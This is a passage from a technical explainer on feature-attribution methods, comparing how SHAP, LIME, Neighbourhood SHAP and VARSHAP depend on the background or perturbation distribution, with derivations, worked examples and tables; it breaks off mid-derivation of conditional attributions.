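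In these experiments, LIME and SmoothGrad both drew perturbations from a normal distribution centred on the instance, with variance 0.1. This is evidence that such a distribution can help answer local questions, but only when the method computes slopes from the draws. LIME does this by fitting a line to them, and neither method uses the Shapley average.

A model's behaviour far from the instance being explained can influence attributions, even in regions with hardly any data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tested this by altering a model only in regions of low data density and computing attributions for 500 held-out points. Attributions under the joint marginal changed drastically, because replacing some features while keeping others creates inputs in those regions.

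### A comparison with a population

The most questionable step in the argument is the claim that a local explanation should depend only on the model's behaviour near the input. "Local" can mean "about one prediction" or "about the model near one input", and SHAP is local in the first sense. Sarpong and Commey (2026) separate these ideas in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In their taxonomy, a reference determines what the prediction is compared with, while a perturbation distribution, as in LIME, determines which neighbourhood counts as local.

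For the bank applicant introduced at the start, SHAP divides the 18-point gap between the predicted risk and the average. If the bank changed how its model treats typical applicants, the average and the gap would change, so the attributions should change too, even if the model stayed the same for everyone resembling this applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the attributions are a poor guide to what a small change would do, but not that they misdescribe the gap.

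Methods that make the same comparison can agree well. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, using the system's average state as the reference for both. The two methods ranked the variable y well ahead of x and z.

A user who wants local behaviour cannot rely on a narrow background alone, because a normal distribution puts some probability outside any neighbourhood and the impossibility theorem still applies. However, a narrower background requires more extreme distant behaviour to shift the score. In the one-feature example, shifting the score by 1 under the uniform background takes a change of about 8 in the slope beyond 0.3. Under a normal centred on the instance, it takes a change of about 9 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and nearly 1,200 with a standard deviation of 0.1.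 The narrow background therefore gives good protection only if the model cannot be that steep.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for the gradient, the most local explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set. A gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or if the developer vouches that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood.

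### Why the average output measures curvature

What does the usual value function measure under an instance-centred normal? Near the instance, a smooth model is approximately

$$f(Z) \approx f(x) + \sum_k f_k\,(Z_k-x_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k,l} f_{kl}\,(Z_k-x_k)(Z_l-x_l)$$

where f_k is the slope along feature k and f_kl are the second derivatives, all taken at the instance. Only absent features contribute, because features in the coalition do not move.

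Averaging over the draws removes every slope term, since each draw is as likely to fall above the instance's value as below it. The terms that multiply two different features also average to zero if the draws are independent. What remains is the squared deviation of each absent feature, whose average is the variance s_k²:

$$v(S) \approx f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k \notin S} s_k^2\, f_{kk}$$

When feature j joins the coalition, its own term disappears from the sum and nothing else changes. This happens for every coalition, so

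$$\phi_j \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_j^2\, f_{jj}$$

The general formula for population-centred normals gives the same result when the mean equals the instance. The score measures the model's curvature along feature j, not its slope. The following one-feature terms, explained at x = 1 with s = 0.5, show how odd the results can look.

| Term | Slope at x = 1 | Second derivative | Exact score | Approximate score |
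|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 2 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (x − 1)² | 0 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| eˣ | 2.72 | 2.72 | −0.36 | −0.34 |

The steepest term has a score of zero. The terms x² and (x − 1)² have the same score, although at x = 1 the first is rising and the second is flat. In a linear model, every feature scores exactly zero at any standard deviation, however large its coefficient.

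The attributions also have a very small sum. By efficiency, they add up to the prediction minus the average output over the neighbourhood, and those two numbers are nearly equal. If an applicant's predicted risk is 30% and near-identical applicants average 29.8%, the attributions must sum to 0.2 percentage points. For a smooth model, halving every standard deviation cuts the attributions to about a quarter of their size.

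The arithmetic is correct, but the score shows whether this prediction is higher or lower than those nearby, which few people who ask for a feature's importance want to know. A positive score means that the model curves downwards at the instance, as at the top of a hill, and a negative score means that it curves upwards, as at the bottom of a valley.

### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues keep the average output but change where the draws come from. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, uses real rows of data and gives more weight to rows near the instance:

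$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, z_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S}, z_{i,\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here z_i is a row of data, D is a distance such as Euclidean distance, and σ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall as distance grows. The weights follow a normal curve centred on the instance and multiply the density of the data, so the background depends on both.

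This restores some of the lost information about slope, because real data are usually unevenly distributed around an instance. For example, if the model is f(x) = x and the data are standard normal, an instance at x = 1 has more rows just below it than just above it, so the weighted average is below 1 and the score is positive. The formula gives φ = xσ²/(σ² + 2), while ordinary SHAP gives φ = x.

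| Bandwidth σ | Score as a share of the ordinary SHAP score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 99.5% |

A very wide bandwidth reproduces ordinary SHAP, and a very narrow one shrinks every score towards zero. This method only partly fixes the problem, because a linear feature still scores zero wherever the data are evenly spread around the instance. Since the scores shrink with the bandwidth, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues advise dividing them by their standard deviation, or by the sum of their absolute values, before comparing them with ordinary SHAP scores.

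For the model that switches at x₁ = 0, the method works as intended. With a bandwidth of 0.5 and x₂ = 2, the formula gives feature 1 a score of 4.31 at x₁ = 0.1, 0.99 at x₁ = 0.5 and 0.04 at x₁ = 1. Ordinary SHAP gives 3.75 at all three. A straight line fitted to the neighbourhood has a different problem. It gives feature 2 a positive score when x₁ is between −0.4 and 0, because the fit includes the steep rise on the other side of the switch.

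The relative scores can change substantially, as a rule-based model in Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' supplement shows. The model outputs x₃ if x₁ or x₂ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise, and every feature of the instance equals 1.001. With data spread uniformly from −2 to 2, ordinary SHAP gives the three features scores of 0.090, 0.090 and 0.819. Neighbourhood SHAP with a bandwidth of 0.5 gives 0.063, 0.074 and 0.079. Feature 3's lead nearly disappears because nearby rows have similar values of x₃, whereas x₁ and x₂ are just above their thresholds in the instance and below them in many nearby rows.

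On real data, narrowing the neighbourhood reversed the signs of some scores. In a model of bicycle rentals, temperature had a positive score under ordinary SHAP but a negative one at small bandwidths for a day with a temperature of 0.82, on a scale where the median was 0.50. The correlation between rentals and temperature was +0.47 across the dataset but −0.08 among observations within 0.05 of that day's temperature. In Boston housing data, the share of lower-status residents had a negative ordinary score but a positive local one for a dwelling in an area where the share was 18.76%. The share's correlation with house value was −0.76 overall but +0.15 among observations within one percentage point of that area's share.

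The correlations make the reversals plausible, but they describe the data rather than the model, and −0.08 is close to zero, though the housing case is somewhat stronger. Both cases also fit the explanation based on lopsided data. Hot days have more neighbours on the cooler side, so if rentals fall slightly with heat, a hot day scores below its neighbours.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tested whether the attributions predict the model's output when some features take values from other rows. With XGBoost models of bicycle, housing and iris data, attributions computed with narrow bandwidths predicted much better than those computed with wide ones when the other rows were close to the instance. The advantage was larger with fewer features, probably because distances are less meaningful when there are many features. This is a weak test of the method's usefulness, because a narrow bandwidth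 fits the attributions to those nearby rows.

A test with a deliberately deceptive model provides stronger evidence. The model predicted reoffending from race alone on inputs that looked real and from an irrelevant column on inputs that looked artificial. Ordinary Kernel SHAP attributed some of the prediction to the irrelevant column, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a bandwidth of 0.5 attributed none to it. Neighbourhood SHAP mixes the instance with similar rows, which produces fewer artificial-looking inputs, so the model seldom used the irrelevant column.

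### VARSHAP

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, keep the instance-centred normal and replace the average. Their value function is the variance of the model's output while the absent features vary:

$$v(S) = \operatorname{Var}\big[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\big], \qquad Z_k \sim N(x_k,\ \alpha\,\hat\sigma_k^2)$$

where σ̂_k² is the variance of feature k in the training data and α is a scale that the user chooses. A feature matters if fixing it at the instance's value makes the output vary less.

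Gajewski and colleagues derive the variance from a few requirements. Adding a constant to every output should not change the measure, so it must use deviations from the local average. Upward and downward deviations of equal size should count equally, and the contributions of independent sources of variation should add up. Suppose two independent sources each move the output up or down by 1 with equal probability. The combined deviation has size 2 half the time and is 0 otherwise. Its square averages 2, which is the sum of the two sources' contributions (1 + 1), but its absolute value averages only 1. The square, up to a constant factor, is the only continuous function of the deviation for which contributions add up for every pair of step sizes.

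For a linear model with coefficients w_j, the attribution is

$$\phi_j = -\,w_j^2\,\alpha\,\hat\sigma_j^2$$

The minus sign appears because the variance falls to zero as features join the coalition, though the paper's appendix omits it. For any smooth model and a small spread, the score is approximately −f_j² s_j², so VARSHAP scores depend on the slope, unlike scores based on the average output. In the model x₁² + x₂ at (2, 1), with both standard deviations equal to 0.1, the average output gives scores of −0.01 and 0. The variance gives −0.16 and −0.01, so the steeper feature's score is much larger in magnitude.

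Squaring the slope removes its sign, so a score cannot show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction. It also exaggerates differences: a feature with five times the slope of another gets 25 times the score. VARSHAP scores cannot divide up the bank applicant's 18 points, because they add up to the local variance of the output, in squared units, rather than the gap between a prediction and an average.

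The method still depends on the population, because each feature's variance in the training data affects the spread of the perturbations. If a distant group's feature values moved further from the rest, that variance would grow, and so would everyone else's scores.

### How VARSHAP performed

Gajewski and colleagues first built two synthetic datasets, each with three groups of patients, A, B and C, of 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000. In one dataset, the outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for everyone. In the other, it was X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂ for group C and unchanged for the rest. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both datasets follow the same rule.

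SHAP gave both features positive scores in the first dataset. In the second, X₁'s score rose and X₂'s became negative. VARSHAP and LIME gave roughly the same scores both times. The pattern was the same for trained neural networks and for models that applied the formulas exactly, so errors in training do not explain it.

This confirms that VARSHAP ignores a distant change, as its design implies. It doesn't show that SHAP made a mistake, because SHAP compares the patient's prediction with an average that changed when group C's predictions did.

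A second synthetic case used the outcome |X₁ + X₂| and an irrelevant third feature. Near the kink where the sum is zero, LIME gave the irrelevant feature a substantial score, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none because both satisfy the dummy axiom. The case is therefore evidence against fitting a line near a kink, but it does not help in choosing between SHAP and VARSHAP.

The larger test used the Digits, Wine Quality and Parkinsons Telemonitoring datasets, with two neural networks and a random forest for each. Gajewski and colleagues ranked eight methods on measures of faithfulness (whether highly scored features affect the output), robustness (whether scores stay stable when the input changes slightly) and complexity (whether the explanation is concise). The table gives each method's average rank over all measures and its rank on one measure of each type, with lower ranks being better.

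| Method | All measures | Faithfulness correlation | Max sensitivity | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARSHAP, spread 0.3 | 3.64 | 2.50 | 1.71 | 5.00 |
| VARSHAP, spread 0.6 | 3.39 | 2.75 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| VARSHAP, spread 1.0 | 3.39 | 2.63 | 3.29 | 2.11 |
| Kernel SHAP, rows of data | 3.74 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 4.44 |
| Kernel SHAP, zero baseline | 4.86 | 5.63 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| LIME, three settings | 5.51 to 5.81 | 6.38 to 7.50 | 6.43 to 7.57 | 4.78 to 7.33 |

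VARSHAP's small overall lead over Kernel SHAP with rows of data comes from its robustness and complexity scores. When the test replaced features with uniform draws, Kernel SHAP ranked first on all three faithfulness measures, including monotonicity correlation, on which VARSHAP is described in the paper's text as leading. When the test replaced features with a fixed "black" value, LIME ranked first on all three and Kernel SHAP with rows of data ranked last on two. The faithfulness rankings therefore depend on the distribution the test uses to perturb features.

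VARSHAP differs from Kernel SHAP in both its value function and its distribution, and either could explain its lead, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of instance-centred normals alone. Testing the variance with a population background, or the average output with an instance-centred normal, could separate the two effects, but the benchmark includes neither combination.

Only the comparison among VARSHAP's own settings isolates the effect of the spread, and in that comparison the narrowest setting did slightly worse overall. A spread of 1.0 tied for first place, even though it is hardly local: it makes each normal distribution as wide as the feature's distribution in the training data. Widening the spread worsened max sensitivity, improved effective complexity and barely affected faithfulness correlation. These results suggest that the spread matters less than the choice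 of method, and they don't show that a tighter neighbourhood is generally better.

### Choosing the spread

If the spread is too narrow, the perturbations can fail to reveal an effect that matters. In the earlier one-split tree, the threshold is 0.5 and the instance is at x = 1, so the usual score is the share of draws below the threshold. If the analyst centres the normal on the instance and estimates this share from 100 draws, the results are as follows.

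| s | Exact score | Chance that all 100 draws miss the threshold | Typical error as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.000001 | nearly 100% | not meaningful |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 10% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | nearly 0% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.40 | nearly 0% | 12% |

At s = 0.1, the explanation does not show that there is a threshold half a unit away. Bilodeau and colleagues had this problem in practice when they set up their local tests. Changes smaller than about 1% of a feature's range sometimes did not change the computed output.

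Estimates for smooth models are also noisy when the spread is small. For x² at x = 2 with s = 0.1, the score is −0.01, but the output varies by about 0.4 from draw to draw. Estimating the score to within 10% takes about 160,000 independent draws, compared with about 1,800 at s = 1. Most of this noise comes from the slope, and an analyst can cancel that part by drawing perturbations in mirror-image pairs around the instance. VARSHAP is less vulnerable on smooth models because it measures the variation itself. With 100 draws, its typical error for a single smooth feature is around 14% at any small spread.

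Neighbourhood SHAP becomes noisy for a different reason: few real rows lie close to the instance. For the hour of day in the bicycle data, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report a standard error of about 582 at the narrowest bandwidth and 131 at the widest. Ordinary SHAP had a standard error of 128 from the same 2,000 rows.

A wide spread avoids these problems, but it lets the model's behaviour far from the instance affect the score, which the method was supposed to prevent. Suppose the tree has another split at 4, above which its output is 5. With s = 0.5, this split has no visible effect on the score of 0.16. With s = 3, about 16% of draws land above 4, and the split, three units from the instance, changes the score to −0.20 even though the nearby threshold is the same.

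No formula determines which spread to choose between these extremes. As a rule of thumb, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest a bandwidth at which the nearest quarter of the rows gets no more than three quarters of the weight. They also recommend plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths. This takes little computation for Neighbourhood SHAP, because changing the bandwidth changes only the weights and requires no new model runs, whereas a normal distribution needs new draws and model runs for each spread. A plot would show a sign reversal like the one between s = 0.5 and s = 3, which can't be seen from a single setting.

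The spread is easiest to defend when it matches a change that someone has in mind, such as the amount of debt an applicant could repay this year. The analyst can then also run the model on the changed inputs instead of computing attributions, or use a background built from counterfactuals. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many model runs it takes to test directly whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false positives.

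## Normal, empirical and shuffled data compared

An analyst who wants to compare an instance with a whole population, not just with its neighbours, usually has data from that population. The analyst can draw absent features from a normal distribution fitted to each column, or directly from the data, either in whole rows or one column at a time. These three backgrounds give the same attributions for some models, but for others the scores differ in size, sign or ranking.

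### When a fitted normal matches the data

Take a model of second degree or lower, built from constants, linear terms, squares and products of two features. Calculating v(S) requires only three kinds of average over the background:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_j]=m_j,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z_j^2]=m_j^2+s_j^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Z_jZ_k]=m_jm_k+c_{jk}$$

Here c_jk is the covariance of features j and k, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. Two backgrounds with the same means, variances and covariances therefore produce the same value for each coalition and the same attribution for each feature, however skewed the data are. If the analyst fits a separate normal to each column, the covariances are zero, so the attributions match those computed from whole rows only if the model doesn't multiply correlated features.

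The attribution of a cubic term depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its mean and standard deviation. The average of Z³ is m³ + 3ms² + γs³, where γ is the skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for any normal distribution. Suppose that income, in multiples of the average, follows an exponential distribution, so that low incomes are the most common and high ones form a long tail. The mean and standard deviation are both 1 and the skewness is 2, so the average of Z³ is 6 under the data and 4 under the fitted normal. At an income of 2, the attribution of x³ is therefore 8 − 6 = 2 under the data and 8 − 4 = 4 under the normal.

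The scores under the data and under the normal distribution are closer for gentler curves. For a smooth term g, the leading part of the gap between them is g‴γs³/6, where g‴ is the third derivative at the mean. For example, at an income of 3, the term e^(x/2) scores 2.48 under the data and 2.61 under the normal distribution.

### Thresholds and skewed columns

A model outputs 1 if income is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and everyone in the data has a positive income. When replacement incomes are drawn from the data, the output never changes, so income gets an attribution of 0. When they are drawn from the fitted normal distribution, 16% of them are below zero and change the output to 0, so income gets an attribution of about 0.16.

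As with the one-split tree, someone above a threshold t gets a score equal to the share of the background at or below t. This share is 1 − e^(−t) for the exponential data and Φ(t − 1) for the fitted normal. The last column of the table uses a normal distribution fitted to the logarithm of income, which rules out negative incomes.

| Threshold | Exponential data | Fitted normal | Normal fitted to log income |
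|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.309 | 0.464 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.839 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.937 |

For someone with an income of 3 and a threshold of 2, income's attribution is similar under the data (0.865) and the fitted normal (0.841). At a threshold of 1, the two differ enough to change a ranking, so a second feature with an attribution of 0.6 would rank below income under the data and above it under the normal. Taking the logarithm of income before fitting the normal reduces the error at thresholds of 0 and 1 but increases it at 4. It is still safer if the model itself uses log income, because a normal fitted to raw income can produce negative values, for which the model has no valid output.

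Small absolute differences can also be large relative ones. With a threshold of 4, someone on an average income scores −0.018 under the data and −0.0013 under the fitted normal, because the normal has a much thinner upper tail. A fraud model that detects rare, very large payments could have this problem.

The mean and standard deviation only loosely constrain the share of values above a given threshold. By Cantelli's inequality, between none and half of a population can lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, whereas the share for a normal distribution is always about 16%. Adjusting the mean and standard deviation can make a normal distribution match the data at almost any two thresholds, but a large collection of decision trees may split on the same feature hundreds of times.

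If the rows are available, drawing from them avoids these errors. A fitted normal is more useful when privacy rules allow the analyst to see only summary statistics. Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues, in *shapr*, a package for the statistics language R, offer a compromise called a Gaussian copula. It converts each column to a normal scale, models the correlations there, and converts the draws back to the column's original distribution. Incomes stay positive and keep their long tail, though the dependence between columns still follows a normal pattern. (The package also makes the draws depend on the kept features.)

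### Whole rows and shuffled columns

Perturbations can be drawn from the data as whole rows (the joint marginal) or as shuffled columns (the product of marginals). Whole rows keep each person's income and savings together. Shuffled columns, which Sundararajan and Najmi call a "contrived distribution", can pair a high income with anyone's savings.

In an additive model, the empirical and shuffled data give the same Shapley scores, because each feature's score depends only on its own column, and shuffling a column doesn't change the values in it.

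For the product f = x₁x₂, they differ. With covariance c, whole rows give these coalition values:

$$v(\varnothing)=m_1m_2+c,\quad v(\{1\})=x_1m_2,\quad v(\{2\})=m_1x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=x_1x_2$$

Feature 1 enters first or second with equal probability, so

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]=\tfrac12(x_1-m_1)(x_2+m_2)-\tfrac12 c$$

Feature 2's score contains the same −c/2. Shuffling sets the covariance c to zero, so each score differs by c/2 between the two backgrounds. Suppose both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their covariance is 0.8, and the instance is (1, 0.5). Each feature scores 0.25 with shuffled columns and −0.15 with whole rows. The signs differ because the prediction of 0.5 is above the shuffled average of 0 but below the whole-row average of 0.8.

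The factor of one half follows from how Herren and colleagues split attributions. Each feature's attribution is its own effect, v({j}) − v(∅), plus an equal share of every interaction that includes the feature. An interaction is whatever a group of features adds beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups. In this example, covariance lowers feature 1's own effect by c and raises the interaction by c. Feature 1 gets half of the interaction, so its score falls by c/2.

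The result extends to any model with two features. If only one feature is absent, its values have the same distribution in whole rows and shuffled columns, so the two methods can differ only in v(∅). By efficiency and the Shapley weights, each feature's score then changes by half of that difference. In the moving-company example, switching from the product of marginals to the joint marginal raised the average output from 0.45 to 0.50 and lowered both scores by 0.025.

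With three or more features, the change can affect some scores more than others and so reorder the features. If the model x₁x₂ above also has a linear third feature with a score of 0.20, that feature ranks last with shuffled columns, where x₁ and x₂ each score 0.25. With whole rows, x₁ and x₂ each score −0.15, so the third feature ranks first by both signed and absolute value.

An advantage of using whole rows is that each feature's attributions average exactly zero if the analyst explains every row and uses the same rows as the background. Swapping an instance and a single baseline reverses the sign of every score, so the comparisons cancel in pairs. With shuffled columns, they need not cancel. For example, in the model x₁x₂, each feature's attributions average c/2 over the real population. The argument for shuffling is that it separates effects more cleanly. Herren and colleagues point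 out that their decomposition matches functional ANOVA, a standard way to divide a function into separate effects and interactions, only if the background draws features independently.

Shuffling also creates more unusual inputs. In *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in bicycle rental and census income data. They built hybrid inputs by keeping some features of a real row and replacing the rest, then trained a classifier to distinguish real rows from hybrids with uniform replacements. They counted a hybrid as outside the data distribution if the classifier's score for "real" was below 0.3.

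| Background | Bicycle rentals | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Joint marginal | 53.8% | 44.8% |
| Single baseline | 66.6% | 75.6% |
| Product of marginals | 75.7% | 69.0% |
| Uniform | 86.6% | 90.1% |

These rates depend on the cut-off of 0.3, so they don't measure how many inputs are impossible. The classifier also learned from uniform hybrids, which may have made those the easiest to detect. Comparing whole rows with shuffled columns is more informative, and whole rows did better on both datasets. Whole rows still produced many unusual inputs because the absent features come from one person and the kept features from another.

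Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, would reject all four backgrounds. They argue that an attribution is valid only if the method uses unmodified data, so they object to SHAP's hybrids as well as LIME's random draws. Their alternative scores a feature by how much more common the instance's value is among rows with the same predicted class than among other rows. This avoids artificial inputs, but a feature the model never uses can score high if it is correlated with one the model does use. Li and Ting accept that Shapley sampling aims instead to describe the model across the whole input space, but they see few practical uses for that.

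### Uniform ranges

Attributions under a uniform background depend heavily on the endpoints of the range. Analysts often set these to the smallest and largest values in the data, so the background depends on the most extreme rows.

If a model outputs income and a person has an income of 3, the person's score under the exponential data is 3 − 1 = 2. Under a uniform distribution, the score is 3 minus the midpoint of the range. The largest of 100 exponential incomes averages 5.19, and the largest of 1,000 averages 7.49. If the range runs from zero to that average, the score is 0.41 for 100 incomes and −0.74 for 1,000, so collecting more data from the same population changes the sign.

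A data-entry error has an even larger effect under uniform sampling. If one of 1,000 incomes is mistakenly entered as 100, the uniform range extends to 100 and the score falls to −47. When values are drawn from the rows of data instead, the error raises the average by only about 0.1, and the score stays near 1.9.

Matching the mean and variance avoids this instability and reproduces the data's attributions for additive models of second degree or lower. The range must then extend √3 standard deviations on either side of the mean. For income it runs from −0.73 to 2.73, so 21% of draws are negative, more than under the fitted normal.

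Uniform draws are easier to defend when the limits have a meaning outside the dataset. For example, an engineer might want to explain a machine's predicted output relative to all its permitted temperature settings, even if operators rarely use some of them.

### Counts and categories

Normal draws are also a poor match for columns that contain only whole numbers. Suppose 80% of applicants have missed no payments, 10% have missed one and 10% have missed two. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.64. If we draw from a normal distribution fitted to this column, 32% of the draws are negative and nearly all the draws are fractional.

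Two trees that detect any missed payment, one by splitting at 0 and the other at 0.5, give the same output for every possible applicant. When values are drawn from the data, an applicant with one missed payment scores 0.80 in both trees. When they are drawn from the fitted normal, the score is 0.32 in the first tree and 0.62 in the second, because many draws fall between 0 and 0.5.

For a yes-or-no column, the simplest solution is to draw ones and zeros at their frequencies in the data. Rounding normal draws doesn't preserve those frequencies. If 5% of applicants have a fraud warning, rounding draws from the fitted normal gives a warning to only about 2%, while uniform draws give one to half. If a warning adds 10 points to a linear model's output, the warning column's Shapley value for an applicant without one is −0.5 at the true frequency and −5 under uniform draws.

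Many models one-hot encode categorical features with more than two values, giving each value its own column, with a one in the column that applies and zeros in the others. Suppose 50% of applicants own their home, 30% rent and 20% live rent-free. A normal draw will practically never contain exactly one 1 and two 0s. Shuffled columns form a valid combination 47% of the time. Whole rows are always valid, but mixing them with an instance can still create an applicant who both owns and rents. This happens if the method keeps the instance's "owns" column and takes "rents" from a renter.

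Treating all the columns of one category as a single player prevents this, because the columns then switch together. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation describes this grouping and also an option to score the columns separately and add up the results. The two methods agree if the category's effect is independent of the model's other features, but not in general.

For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 only if "owns" is 1, "rents" is 0 and "salaried" is 1. The instance is a salaried owner, and the baseline is a renter without a salary. The output reaches 1 only after all three columns switch, so each scores 1/3. Adding the two housing columns gives housing 2/3 and salary 1/3. If the housing columns switch together, housing and salary each score 1/2. Real applicants never own and rent at once, so the check on "rents" is redundant and the extra credit for housing comes from the encoding. Grouping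 the columns is therefore better than adding their scores when the software allows it.

### What common tools draw from

The most widely used tools differ in which background they use, and sometimes a single optional argument determines it.

| Tool and option | Where absent values come from |
|---|---|
| SHAP, Independent masker or KernelExplainer | Whole rows of a background the user supplies |
| SHAP, TreeExplainer with a background | Whole rows of that background |
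| SHAP, TreeExplainer without a background | Counts of training rows at each branch of the tree |
| LIME, default binning | A random bin in each column, then a normal draw cut off at the bin's edges |
| LIME, binning turned off | A normal with each column's training mean and standard deviation |
| shapr, "independence" | Training rows, without regard to the kept features |
| shapr, "gaussian" or "copula" | A fitted distribution, given the kept features |
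| shapr, "empirical" | Training rows, weighted by similarity on the kept features |

In SHAP, a masker replaces absent values. The Independent masker keeps each background row together instead of shuffling the columns, so it assumes that absent features are independent of kept ones but not of each other. According to SHAP's documentation, it subsamples any background of more than 100 rows down to 100 by default.

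For KernelExplainer, SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. Summarizing the data saves time, but it can also change the attributions. If the analyst replaces the exponential incomes with their mean of 1, the "income above 2" model gives someone with an income of 3 an attribution of 1 instead of 0.865. SamplingExplainer is an alternative for large backgrounds. According to SHAP's documentation, it can use the whole training set because it only samples rows from it.

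According to SHAP's documentation, TreeExplainer's "auto" setting, the default since version 0.47, uses whole rows of background data if the user supplies them. Laberge and Pequignot analysed this version of the algorithm. If the user supplies none, TreeExplainer follows both branches whenever it reaches a split on an absent feature, and weights them by how many training rows went each way. Scott Lundberg, SHAP's creator, described the implied distribution as "the distribution generated by the tree" in an email to Sundararajan and Najmi.

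Suppose the tree in the moving-company model splits first on "male" and then on "good lifter". With the past applicants as the background, "male" scores 0.050 and "good lifter" 0.450. Leaving out the background argument raises the score for "male" by more than half, to 0.078, and lowers the score for "good lifter" to 0.422. The scores change because the tree has counts only for men at the second split, and 56% of men lift well, compared with 50% of all applicants.

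LIME doesn't compute Shapley attributions, but analysts who want normal perturbations may look to its sampler as a model. Its documentation describes drawing numerical values from a normal distribution with the training means and standard deviations, and categorical values at their training frequencies. But by default LIME first divides numerical columns into quartiles, so the draws follow the data more closely than a single normal distribution would. A separate option, off by default, centres the normal distribution on the instance. SLDS LMU's *LIME and Sampling* describes an implementation whose normal option applies to every numerical feature, including those far from bell-shaped.

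Version 1.0.8 of shapr, released in January 2026 (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), has no default option, so the user has to choose one. Its "gaussian" option adjusts the draws to the features that are kept, unlike the independent normal in the earlier examples. The "gaussian", "copula" and "empirical" options accept only numerical columns, so categories need one-hot encoding first, which brings the problems that normal draws cause in one-hot columns. The package also has options that handle mixed data directly, such as "ctree", which uses decision trees to find suitable training rows.

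To use independent normal draws or shuffled columns in SHAP, an analyst can generate the rows separately and supply them as the background. The Independent masker will still reduce 10,000 generated rows to 100 unless the analyst raises its limit.

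## Independent or correlated perturbations

The backgrounds compared so far draw absent features without regard to the features that a coalition keeps. If the instance is a person 195 cm tall and the method keeps the height, the replacement weight comes from the whole population, so some of the resulting hybrids are 195 cm tall and weigh 45 kg. A conditional distribution makes such mismatches rarer by drawing the weight from people of about that height. Its value function is

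$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

where X is a random member of the population. This is the model's average output among people who share the kept values. Scores based on it are conditional attributions, and scores based on draws that ignore the kept features are marginal attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two coincide when the features are independent, so the choice matters only for dependent features. With strong correlations, it can reverse a ranking or give nearly half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

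### Conditional draws from a normal distribution

A normal distribution for several features at once has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which contains the features' variances and covariances. If some of the features are known, the rest still follow a normal distribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, draw the absent features from it, using the standard formulas for its mean and covariance:

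$$\text{mean}=\mu_A+B\,(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \text{covariance}=\Sigma_{AA}-B\,\Sigma_{SA},\qquad\text{with } B=\Sigma_{AS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$$

A is the set of absent features, and the subscripts mark the matching parts of μ and Σ. The matrix B gives the expected change in each absent feature per unit increase in each kept feature, with the other kept features held fixed. The first formula shifts the absent features' means according to how far the kept values lie from their own means. The second subtracts the variation that the kept features account for. With two features and correlation r, keeping feature 1 gives feature 2 a mean of m₂ + r(s₂/s₁)(x₁ − m₁) and a standard deviation of s₂√(1 − r²).

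Suppose heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10, weights average 70 kg with a standard deviation of 12, and the correlation is 0.5. If replacement weights are drawn conditional on height, those for someone 195 cm tall average 85 kg with a standard deviation of 10.4. A weight of 45 kg is 3.8 standard deviations below that mean but only 2.1 below the population mean.

### Credit for an unused feature

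Consider the linear model f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Keeping feature 1 alone moves the expected value of feature 2 from 0 to rx₁, and keeping feature 2 alone moves the expected value of feature 1 to rx₂. The coalition values are therefore

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=b_1x_1+r\,b_2x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=b_2x_2+r\,b_1x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$$

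Averaging feature 1's effect over the two orders of entry gives

$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac r2\,\big(b_2x_1-b_1x_2\big)$$

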